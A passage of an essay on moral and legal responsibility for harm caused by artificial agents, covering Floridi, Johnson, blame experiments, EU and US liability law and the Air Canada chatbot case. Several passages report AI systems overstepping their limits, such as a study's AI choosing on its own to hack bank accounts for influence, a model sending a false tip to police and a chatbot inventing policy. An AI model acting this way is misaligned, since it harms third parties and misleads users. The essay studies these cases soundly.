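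But real back propagation adjusts each weight according to how strongly it affects the error. For example, a tiny network might multiply two inputs, 1 and 0.1, by weights of 0.5 and add the results, giving an output of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the output should have been 0 and the error is half the square of the difference, the error changes at a rate of 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 with the first weight and 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 with the second. Training therefore changes the first weight ten times as much. Floridi's third step also works backward from the outcome, but it would make both contributors equally responsible.

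Floridi takes the idea of responsibility without fault from strict liability, where a claimant must show that the defendant's activity, animal or product harmed her, but not that the defendant was careless. The law commonly applies it to people who keep dangerous animals, operate nuclear plants or make defective goods. He calls strict liability an inspiration rather than a template. The law can make a company liable for what its employees do, for example, whereas he wants responsibility to remain with each individual agent.

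Floridi takes the concept of common knowledge from logic. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the water company wrote privately to each household about the new rule, Alice would know that she was responsible for the pressure, but she wouldn't know whether Bob knew that he was too. If it announced the rule at a meeting that they both attended, she could expect him to be careful, and she could complain if he wasn't. Floridi hopes that agents who all know they will be responsible will restrain themselves and one another, so that the harm never happens.

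Faultless responsibility does not determine which outcomes are good. In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2013) introduced the term "infraethics" for arrangements that are morally neutral in themselves but make good or bad behaviour easier. Faultless responsibility is part of such arrangements. A town could use it to manage a water shortage, but a price-fixing cartel could use it just as well by making every member responsible whenever prices fell.

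### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the mechanism with two Dutch court cases. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side if they don't endanger anyone. Suppose that Alice and Bob are doing so when Carol draws level with them. Any two of them could safely ride together, but three abreast are a hazard. In 1948, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that each of the three cyclists in such a case was entirely responsible, because each could easily remove the hazard by dropping back. The ruling holds Alice and Bob responsible as well as Carol, although it seems natural to hold only her responsible because there was no hazard until she arrived. It therefore gives cyclists a reason not to join a pair, and a reason to drop back when someone joins theirs.

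In 1931 the same court had reached a different result in a case about moored boats. The law allowed up to three to moor side by side on the river Merwede, and a fourth tied up alongside them. All four boats were necessary for the obstruction, but the court held only the fourth responsible, because correcting the situation would have been much harder for the others. Floridi concludes that people need to use judgement when they trace responsibility back.

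The rulings support faultless responsibility less than they seem to, because in both, the court held responsible exactly those who could easily have ended the hazard. A cyclist who knows the rule, sees a third rider arrive and stays where he is has done something wrong, even if it is minor. The fault is clearer when the rule is common knowledge, because somebody who knows a rule and can easily follow it is usually at fault for breaking it. The sprinkler owners were asleep and did not know what the other controllers were doing, so neither ruling implies that they are responsible for the fire.

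### Floridi's replies

Floridi agrees that it can seem unfair to make people responsible for something they did not intend. He answers that some cases are tragic, and people are responsible even though they could have done nothing to prevent the evil. He refers to the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who argued that we are responsible for the outcomes of what we do even when they depend on bad luck. In other cases, he thinks common knowledge of the rule in advance at least partly makes up for the missing intention.

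His second answer is good, but it applies only to people who can use the warning. He admits in his first that the mechanism is sometimes unfair. This unfairness would be easier to accept if "responsible" meant only that Alice should say what her controller did and help prevent another fire. The paper isn't consistent about this. It describes the source of an outcome as "blameable" or praiseworthy for it, but later says the purpose is to prevent evil and promote good, not to blame or punish anybody.

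Another objection is that nobody would adopt such a system. Floridi replies that we already use a crude version of it when we blame chief executives, generals and prime ministers for their subordinates' mistakes, even ones they knew nothing about. His mechanism would spread responsibility more finely. But leaders usually accept that burden when they take office, and Alice accepted no comparable role when she bought a sprinkler. Even though General Yamashita had accepted command, many people thought it unjust to execute him for his troops' crimes.

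Floridi also acknowledges two dangers. Cautious people may do most of the work of avoiding harm, as careful drivers on a motorway make room for reckless ones. A prudent cyclist might never ride beside a friend, for fear that a stranger would join them. People might also stop taking part in useful activities altogether. He proposes incentives for reasonable risks, something like insurance, and continued blame for individuals who are reckless. He would also allow responsibility to vary with people's ability to avoid the outcome. For example, if two cyclists are chained together and riding to a locksmith, neither can drop back when a third arrives.

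### When the contributor is a program

Floridi allows programs to be nodes in the network. A node needs essentially the three properties that Floridi and Sanders used to define an agent in 2004, and Floridi later wrote that most humans and some artificial agents have them. The sprinkler controllers appear to qualify, so the third step makes each controller fully morally responsible for the fire. Yet Floridi and Sanders had said that moral responsibility requires the right intentional states and that blaming a program makes no sense.

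The paper mentions a real example, the programs known as bots that made about 15 per cent of all edits to Wikipedia in 2014. People approve these bots and can switch them off, but Floridi describes them as making decisions by themselves and learning from their surroundings. He says responsibility for their mistakes is clearly a matter of distributed action, but leaves it for another article.

The conflict goes away if "responsible" has a weaker meaning in the later paper, so that calling a node responsible means only that it contributed to the outcome and that others may try to correct it. A controller can be responsible in this sense. Correcting it would mean changing its software or disconnecting it, which Floridi and Sanders called censure in 2004. But Alice would then be responsible only in this weaker sense too, and a family that wanted an explanation from somebody could not get one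 from the mechanism.

It would be better to trace responsibility through the program to people. Back propagation is a model for this, because the calculation continues past a node in the middle of a network to the connections that feed into it. Similarly, strict liability for animals falls on the keeper. On this reading, the controller remains an accountable source in the 2004 paper's sense, while the people who designed, sold and installed it are candidates for responsibility.

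This reading would also explain the purpose of common knowledge. An announcement can certainly affect the manufacturer of a sprinkler controller, which could respond by simulating a town full of controllers before selling them. It cannot make the controller itself more careful, though it might affect an agent built on a language model if somebody included it in the agent's instructions.

### Is full responsibility fair to minor contributors?

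Several people can be held fully responsible for the same thing without contradiction. If two burglars carry off a safe that neither could lift alone, each is guilty of the whole theft. Full responsibility can also give each person a stronger incentive to prevent harm. Suppose we treat responsibility as a sum of money, and ten engineers build a controller with a 1 per cent chance of causing €1 million of damage. The expected damage is €10,000, and a test costing €5,000 would prevent it. If the engineers share responsibility equally, each expects to lose €1,000, so none has a selfish reason to pay for the test. If each is responsible for the full amount, each expects to lose €10,000 and would pay for the test unless she was sure that a colleague had already done so.

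Too much caution can also waste money. With the same figures, ten engineers who did not trust one another might each pay for the test, spending €50,000 in total to avoid an expected loss of €10,000. Assigning the test to one of them would cost €5,000.

The burglars, however, both meant to steal the safe, while Alice only watered her lawn. The pressure would have fallen almost as far without her, so it isn't even clear that she belongs in the network. Floridi considers it conceptually uncontroversial to identify the agents that caused an outcome, but he leaves the choice of a theory of causation to future work. If every tiny contribution counts, thousands of people will be fully responsible for almost everything. If a contribution must make a difference to the outcome, perhaps none of the 2,000 owners counts, as with the pilots over Dresden.

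He could reply that the default is only a starting point, and that Alice's inability to foresee the fire should reduce her responsibility. But once we excuse everyone who could not have known or could not have acted, we are left with much the same people whom Feinberg, or Fischer and Ravizza, would pick out. The proposal then changes only the burden of proof, since each contributor has to show why she should not answer. Nissenbaum's presumption that somebody is answerable for a malfunction shifts the burden in a similar way. That burden is reasonable for a manufacturer that has the records and the engineers, but it is much harder for 2,000 people with sprinklers to meet.

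### Paying without being to blame

Legal strict liability is easier to defend than faultless moral responsibility because it concerns money, which can be spread over many people in a way that blame can't. If a manufacturer expects its 100,000 controllers to cause €600,000 of damage a year, it can buy insurance or add about €6 to the price of each. Customers then share the cost, and no family has to bear the loss of a house alone. Floridi says that moral responsibility may lead to legal liability but is independent of it. A company that pays under strict liability hasn't admitted wrongdoing by paying, and it still has any moral duty it had to explain what happened.

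The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends strict liability to software. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, it expressly counts software as a product, and under its preamble the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Some will probably be late. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The delay matters because a directive normally binds companies only through national law.

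Even when liability does not depend on fault, the family whose house burnt down would have to prove that the controller was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people were entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. In deciding whether it was defective, the court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale and how the controller can be expected to interact with other products. If technical complexity makes the defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the family need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, where appropriate, to present it in an understandable form.

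Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. A company might use this defence for anything a machine learnt in use, the behaviour that worried Matthias. But the directive removes the defence for defects due to software still under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The sprinkler company therefore could not avoid liability simply because its controllers selected two in the morning after they left the factory.

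Another defence could leave the family without compensation. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This is harder to prove than reasonable care. Engineers could have discovered the sprinkler problem by simulating 2,000 controllers at once, so the company might well lose even if no ordinary engineer would have thought to try that. But the defence could succeed for a new kind of AI system with a fault that no existing test could reveal.

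The European Union's list of liable parties is much shorter than Floridi's network. The manufacturer and the makers of defective components come first. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, importers and certain other firms are added. Sellers and online marketplaces can also be liable if they fail to identify who supplied the product. All of these parties are people or companies, not programs. The list leaves out the engineer who overlooked the fault and the owners who ran their sprinklers, though Floridi would begin by holding them all responsible.

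The law does something like his third step within its shorter list. If the learning software came from a separate firm and made the controller defective, the family can demand full compensation from either company (joint and several liability). The family is compensated only once, and the company that pays can try to recover some or all of the money from the other under national law. The manufacturer can waive that right by contract if the software firm is very small. Faultless moral responsibility has no equivalent way to divide the burden among the contributors afterwards.

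The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If an email filter destroyed someone's family photographs, they might have a claim under these rules, but not if it hid a job offer from them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Claims for financial losses depend on contracts and other national law.

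The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough. Recent incidents have also drawn attention to harm that AI agents do during testing, which Jahangir (2026) discusses in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The product rules may not help there, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it has not put the product on the market or into service.

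### The SAFE AI Act

In the United States, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives have published a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a separate Democratic proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

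Under the SAFE rule, as under Floridi's default, a developer could not defend itself by saying it did not intend the result. But the rule would apply only to developers, so Alice, who only owned a sprinkler, would owe nothing, whereas Floridi's default makes her fully responsible. The rule would suit the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, who had neither bought nor used the model, though the tip can hardly have done them much harm. The EU directive would give the police no claim, because it compensates only individuals.

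However, a developer can still be at fault for an unintended action if it was careless in failing to prevent it. Hashim and colleagues call the liability regime ambitious but do not say whether a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution would also have to pay. If so, the regime would impose strict liability and cover cases where nobody is at fault. If victims had to prove negligence, they would receive no compensation in those cases. The sponsors also want civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Such penalties punish a company for breaking a rule, whereas liability makes it compensate for a loss.

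As of early December 2026, the draft is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. For now, Americans harmed by someone else's AI agent must rely mainly on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products.

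## Does calling the machine accountable excuse the people behind it?

A company facing such a lawsuit may want to answer that its machine acted by itself. Floridi and Sanders did not set out to help such a company, but they say one benefit of their proposal is that people can "stop the regress of looking for the responsible individual" when something bad happens. The regress is a search that passes from the program to the programmer, then perhaps to the manager who set the deadline and the supplier who sold a faulty component, without reaching anyone who clearly deserves blame. If people accept that the source of an evil is sometimes neither a human nor a group of humans, they can end the search at the machine. Floridi and Sanders also hoped to free the development of artificial agents from the assumption that some human is always accountable for what software does, a change that developers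 would welcome but the people harmed by their products might not.

### When may the search stop?

Floridi and Sanders still assign duties to developers. They compare people who make artificial agents to the demiurge, the craftsman god who makes the world in Plato's *Timaeus*, and hold them "divinely" responsible for the creation and well-being of what they make. They call this an ethics of creative stewardship. A steward looks after something over time, so the maker of an email filter would have to build it well and monitor it after selling it.

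They say very little about how this would work, and it fits awkwardly with another of their claims. They recommend dealing directly with a harmful agent partly because the idea of its "creator" may be neither appropriate nor well defined. But if nobody can say who created the filter, its steward is just as unclear. It would be better to treat whoever can change or withdraw the filter now as its steward, because that is usually much easier to establish than who wrote it.

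Stewardship also limits the benefit that Floridi and Sanders claim. Suppose a hospital's dispensing robot confuses two similar packages, and the manufacturer ignores three reports of the problem. The robot then gives a patient the wrong drug. The robot is the accountable source of the harm, but the manufacturer neglected its duty as steward and deserves blame. An investigator who stopped at the robot would miss that neglect.

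So investigators can end their search at the machine only after they have checked the conduct of the people who made, sold and maintained it. Floridi and Sanders could accept this, because they say only that the source is sometimes not human. But then the benefit of calling the machine accountable is fairly small. It keeps investigators from blaming somebody for the sake of it after a proper search, but it does not shorten the search.

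### Landmines and worms

Deborah Johnson thinks it is dangerous to call computers moral agents, because doing so disconnects what they do from the people who build and use them. Johnson, in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions that philosophers commonly require of an action open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
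2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on a patient, someone it can help or harm.

Computers meet the last four. For example, a change in a computer's internal state can cause it to send a signal that switches off a life-support machine, killing the patient. But computers fail the first because they have no mental states. Even if someone called their internal states mental, she argues, none of them would be an intending to act. To illustrate, she imagines that John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary and that each has a gun within reach. Only John shoots. He formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and she attributes the difference to their freedom.

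An obvious objection to this part of the argument is that some computers are unpredictable too, so perhaps they are also free. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether their unpredictability is like human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. That is a reason to doubt that computers are moral agents, but it doesn't support her conclusion that they never can be.

Johnson's other argument doesn't depend on freedom. Suppose soldiers bury a landmine, and years later a child steps on it and dies. Neither the soldiers nor the mine's designer meant to kill that child, and none of them was nearby. But the explosion differs from a lightning strike, because the designer chose to make a device that explodes under any footstep and the soldiers chose where to put it. She concludes that whenever people act with an artefact, we should evaluate its designer, its user and the artefact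 itself.

Landmines do not learn, so she adds the case of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. It learns from experience which methods work best, and eventually neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it gets in. She thinks this changes nothing important. The program learns the way its designer programmed it to, and people who release something they do not fully understand are taking a risk.

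The worm is an easy case, though, because its designer built it to break into other people's computers. The garden sprinklers that drained the town's water supply are a harder case. People designed and installed their controllers, so there are people to question about the fire, but it doesn't follow that any of them took an unreasonable risk.

If Johnson's five conditions are correct, she refutes the claim that a computer can be a moral agent by itself. She does not refute the separation of accountability from responsibility, and she needs something like it, because she counts the landmine's own behaviour as part of what killed the child, though nobody would blame the landmine. Her argument works best against people who misuse the separation by inferring that no person was responsible because a machine acted independently. That inference fails because people made the machine independent and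 can be asked why they did.

### Keeping machines tethered to people

In *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), Johnson and Miller criticize Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction. They borrow the idea of "interpretive flexibility" from the sociology of technology. While a technology is new, different groups understand it differently, and the understanding that prevails affects how it develops. The standard example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Athletic young men saw it as a test of daring, while many other people saw it as a machine that threw riders over the handlebars, and the second view encouraged manufacturers to develop the lower, safer bicycle. Johnson and Miller see the dispute about artificial moral agents as a similar struggle over how people will understand computers. They conclude that, where responsibility is concerned, we should describe computers in ways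 that keep them tethered to the people who create and deploy them.

In Floridi and Sanders's example, a camera films what the two hospital attendants, H and W, do to the patient. The footage doesn't show who programmed the artificial attendant, who decided it was ready to treat people or who was supposed to maintain it. Someone who only wants to know how the patient died may not need those facts, but anyone who used the footage to decide who should answer for her death would leave out nearly all the candidates.

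Floridi and Sanders can reply that their method requires people to state which level of abstraction they are using, so that others can see what it omits. This reply is fair, and it means that Johnson and Miller have found a danger in applying the method rather than a mistake in separating accountability from responsibility. The danger is still real, because a company that announces that "the algorithm made an error" has chosen a level of abstraction and is unlikely to name the people that level omits.

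Loose talk about autonomy can have the same effect. According to Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), engineers may call a drone autonomous because it can take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without help. This requires far less autonomy than choosing its own targets, and an operator may still have to watch the drone and take over in bad conditions. But a newspaper reader who takes "autonomous" in its everyday sense may think that nobody was in control.

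The same article argues that if a responsibility gap ever appears, the cause will be people's decisions to deploy machines without knowing how they will behave, not the machines' complexity. It recommends that developers deal with responsibility early, for instance by building in recorders that let investigators reconstruct an accident. In its example of a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver remote consultations, the engineers have to test the robot, the hospital has to train the staff who work with it, and the buyer should have checked that it would not disrupt other procedures. This is good advice, and a hospital that assigned those duties in advance would find it much harder to blame the robot later. But Technology and Society starts from the principle that human beings are always responsible for artificial agents, and Matthias would dispute that. A decision to deploy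 a machine can be reasonable and still lead to harm that nobody could have foreseen.

### Machines that change their own rules

In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They think of the agent as following a table of rules that the designer can see but the user cannot. For example, an email filter's table might include a rule to hide any message that mentions lottery winnings.

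Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that an agent that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. Floridi and Sanders would agree in part, because a filter that cannot change its rules is not adaptable and so is not an agent at the designer's level. But a filter with a fixed table and a long memory might treat similar messages differently from one month to the next, and a user who could not see the table might reasonably think it was learning. Floridi and Sanders would let her call it an agent, while Grodzinsky and colleagues would still judge it by its table, which seems right for deciding how much the designer is responsible for.

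They then consider an agent that can modify its whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, and argue that its designer still retains "strong moral responsibility". This is plausible, because someone who lets a filter rewrite all its rules has chosen to give up control over it. The officer who arms a child soldier makes a similar choice. The argument refutes the idea that designers become less responsible the more their machines change themselves, but accountability can still be separate from responsibility, because the filter can be the accountable source of a mistake for which the designer is responsible.

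"Strong" is also a vague measure. Suppose two designers build filters that can rewrite their own rules, and one adds a fixed limit so that her filter can move messages to another folder but never delete them. If both filters start hiding job offers, her customers can still find theirs. She seems to have less to answer for than the other designer, although the two filters' tables are otherwise equally modifiable.

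Most of today's language models resemble the agent with a fixed table, because their weights don't change while people use them. This classification would make their developers fully responsible for whatever the models do. That seems too simple, because a developer can't check billions of weights by reading them, so she may have a better excuse for a particular answer than a designer who wrote 200 rules by hand. But she knew she couldn't check the weights this way when she released the model, and people can fairly ask what she did about it.

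### Does blaming the machine protect its maker?

The worry about misuse is partly a psychological prediction that people who blame a machine will blame the people behind it less. Nissenbaum made a similar prediction when she warned against blaming the computer. Psychologists and philosophers have since tested parts of this prediction.

*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 40 students talked with a robot, Robovie, before it wrongly told them they had lost a game and denied them a $20 prize. In 50-minute interviews, the students held Robovie less accountable than they would have held a human. Half of them thought the robot was conscious, but only about 30 per cent believed it had emotions (Ackerman, *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*). The experiment shows that people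 will blame a convincing machine, which is only half of the prediction.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States a story about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a new fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anybody became ill. Each participant read one of the 12 versions and rated from 1 to 7 how much blame Jarvis deserved.

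The most important factor was whether Jarvis knew. But when people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the subcontractor. They also blamed the robot less if it knowingly caused illness than if it knowingly took the risk and rain diluted the fertiliser in time. This is strange because worse results usually lead to more blame. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people suffer serious harm, others look past the robot for a responsible human. If so, Nissenbaum's fear would be wrong in the cases that matter most. But this is a guess, because Stuart and Kneer didn't ask participants how much they blamed the farming company that employed or used Jarvis in every version. The difference between the two robot stories was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), with about 43 people reading each version.

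### When the user asks for money

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments that measured blame for both the machine and the people involved. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. In some versions, the user tells it to do so. In others, the user only asks it to make money, or the system adopts the goal by itself to gain more influence. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without blaming the other less.

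| What happened | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack banks | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

It is reasonable to blame a user less for asking for money than for ordering a bank robbery, so the table alone does not show that the machine provided an excuse. Another experiment gives more direct evidence. Participants read the story in which the user asks for money, but Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user fell to 28, even though the user had done nothing different. The two parts received 70 and 79. Separate groups of people read the two versions, and their average ages differed (about 38 and 45), so the comparison needs repeating.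 Still, it suggests that describing an AI in more detail can lead people to blame its user less.

The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the banks. Participants gave the human hacker about 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. People may hold humans to a higher standard even when they are willing to blame machines.

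The experiment most relevant to the company behind a machine added a developer to the story. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered in tests that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the user only asked for money, the developer had never run the tests. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. Participants blamed the AI more and the user less in the second version than in the first, but their blame of the developer did not differ significantly.

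So the AI's choice of illegal means seems to have protected the user but not the developer. The evidence is only suggestive, because the developer's conduct also differed between the versions. If participants thought skipping the tests was worse than ignoring the results, that could have hidden some protection the AI's choice gave the developer. A better test would keep the developer's conduct the same and vary only what the AI does.

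### When the machine cannot pay

A machine cannot be a defendant, so a court has to decide what to do with the blame that people want to put on it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four stories, in which generative AI contributed to a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript or the loss of business data. They first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. Then they learnt that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

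About 36 per cent of the participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. One gave it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting a company's files, and thought the firm behind the AI deserved no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This is the inference Johnson fears. Another participant gave the AI 35 per cent for the same deletion but noted that it could delete files only if the firm's settings allowed it.

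Three participants who read about the leaked manuscript gave the same division in their first answers, and their second answers show what can happen to the AI's share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

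Participant A transferred the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B divided it among the company, the user and the victim in proportion to their existing shares. Participant C moved all of it to the victim and the user, and also reduced the company's share. Suppose that the victim lost $100,000, that her share of fault reduces her compensation, and that each defendant pays only its own share. Under A's allocation, she can recover $55,000 from the company and $35,000 from the user. Under C's, she can recover $30,000 from the company and $45,000 from the user. If the user has no money, the victim receives $25,000 less under C's allocation than under A's.

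Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". With A's answer as the baseline, some of the AI's fault leaked to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI. But this baseline counts B's answer as a leak, although B did not favour the company over anyone else. With B's answer as the baseline, the figure falls to 27 per cent. The lower figure better shows whether people shield the company, and it is still high enough to matter to a victim.

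The experiment is limited evidence that blaming an AI excuses a company. The shares of fault had to add up to 100 per cent, so any fault given to the AI reduced another party's share. Every participant also began with the AI on the list, whereas real jurors never see it there. A control group that divided the fault among three parties from the beginning, without the AI, would show whether being able to blame the AI has any lasting effect.

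It is also unclear who is most likely to excuse the people behind a machine. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo, which found that attributing a mind to an AI increases blame for the AI and reduces accountability for the human. But Nguyen and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much fault participants assigned to the AI and how strongly they believed that everyday AI systems can plan (0.12) or feel (0.11). Perhaps the participants blamed the AI simply because it was the nearest cause.

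The proposed remedy would let victims recover the full compensation they are owed from any company or user who was careless with generative AI. After C's answer, the victim could then collect $75,000 from the company even if the user had no money. She would still lose $15,000 because C's answer increased her share of the fault.

### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes blame the person closest to the machine rather than the machine itself. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a highly automated system, a human operator with little real control may take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

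One of her examples is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The confused pilots put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them few chances to practise flying by hand at high altitude, and it then returned control to them without warning when they were least prepared.

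The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is a less clear example because the driver of the self-driving test car was at fault and therefore not a scapegoat. But federal investigators found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision and never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. They criticised the company for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and only the driver has a criminal conviction, so a person can deserve some blame and still receive more than her share.

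Floridi and Sanders's proposal might help in such cases. Someone who regards the driving software, and not just the driver, as a source of the death will want to know why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian. That question leads to the engineers who designed it and the managers who put it on the road. Identifying the machine as a source can therefore draw attention to the people behind it, as long as the inquiry doesn't stop at the machine.

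### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known legal decision on blaming a machine arose from a dispute over a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the discount afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

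The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. A customer, he reasoned, had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

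The decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is sound. If the chatbot met Floridi and Sanders's conditions for being an agent, it was the source of the wrong answer in their sense. The airline was still responsible, because it had put the chatbot there and had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Because Rivers found the airline at fault, the case doesn't settle what should happen if a company takes every reasonable precaution and its chatbot still misleads someone.

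Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a separate agent. Employees are separate agents, and their employers are normally liable for what they do at work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two together, and the total of 64 per cent exceeded the 60 per cent threshold at which the state makes a defendant pay other defendants' shares too. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, a company would gain nothing by insisting on the system's independence, because the system's share of the fault would be added to the company's.

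### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, Assembly Bill 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Its definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so a developer can't escape the rule by making its product more independent.

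The law does not introduce strict liability. The person suing must still prove whatever the ordinary law requires, such as negligence or a defective product. Defendants keep their other defences. They can present evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, and they can argue that another person or organisation was at fault.

A developer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its system learnt to do something harmful on its own, but it can still say that no reasonable developer would have foreseen this. Both defences may describe the same event, and courts have had less than a year to work out how to distinguish them. The second is a better subject for a trial because it is about people. To assess it, the court has to ask what the developer tested, what earlier complaints it received and what other developers knew at the time. Anyone who took Floridi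 and Sanders's idea of stewardship seriously would ask the same questions.

Colorado's approach is narrower. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability for unlawful discrimination between developers and deployers based on how much each was at fault, leaving none for the software.

Neither rule prevents a company from blaming its customers. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. In a November 2025 court filing, the company argued that his "misuse" of the chatbot had caused or contributed to any harm. A company could still make that argument under AB 316, because it would be blaming a person and not the machine.

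## Could an artificial agent be responsible as well as accountable?

Laws that stop a company from blaming its machine are based on the assumption that the machine is not responsible for anything. Floridi and Sanders agreed because they thought machines lack the right intentional states, but they never listed those states. This omission mattered little in 2004, when machines such as email filters could not discuss their mistakes. A chatbot can now debate whether a lie was justified, admit that it was wrong and behave differently for the rest of the conversation. Whether these abilities bring it any closer to deserving blame depends on what responsibility requires.

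### Apology, correction and blame

A decent person who does wrong usually apologises, changes her behaviour and deserves some blame. In a machine, an apology and a change in behaviour can occur separately, and neither shows that the machine deserves blame.

| | Can it apologise or explain? | Does it change after correction? | Does it deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter | No | Yes | No |
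| Chatbot without a memory | Yes | Only until the conversation ends | Disputed |
| Unrepentant swindler | He can but won't | No | Yes |

The chatbot may apologise to one customer for inventing a refund rule and then invent the same rule for the next, because its weights haven't changed. The swindler deserves blame even though he neither apologises nor changes, so he must have something else that the filter lacks.

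### Does blame require feeling?

One suggestion is that a responsible agent must be conscious. Himma thinks that knowing right from wrong takes several abilities: having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Consciousness is not on this list, but Himma thinks every ability on it presupposes consciousness. He also thinks that accountability, in the sense of moral responsibility, makes sense only for conscious beings, because it is irrational to praise or censure something that cannot feel pride or shame.

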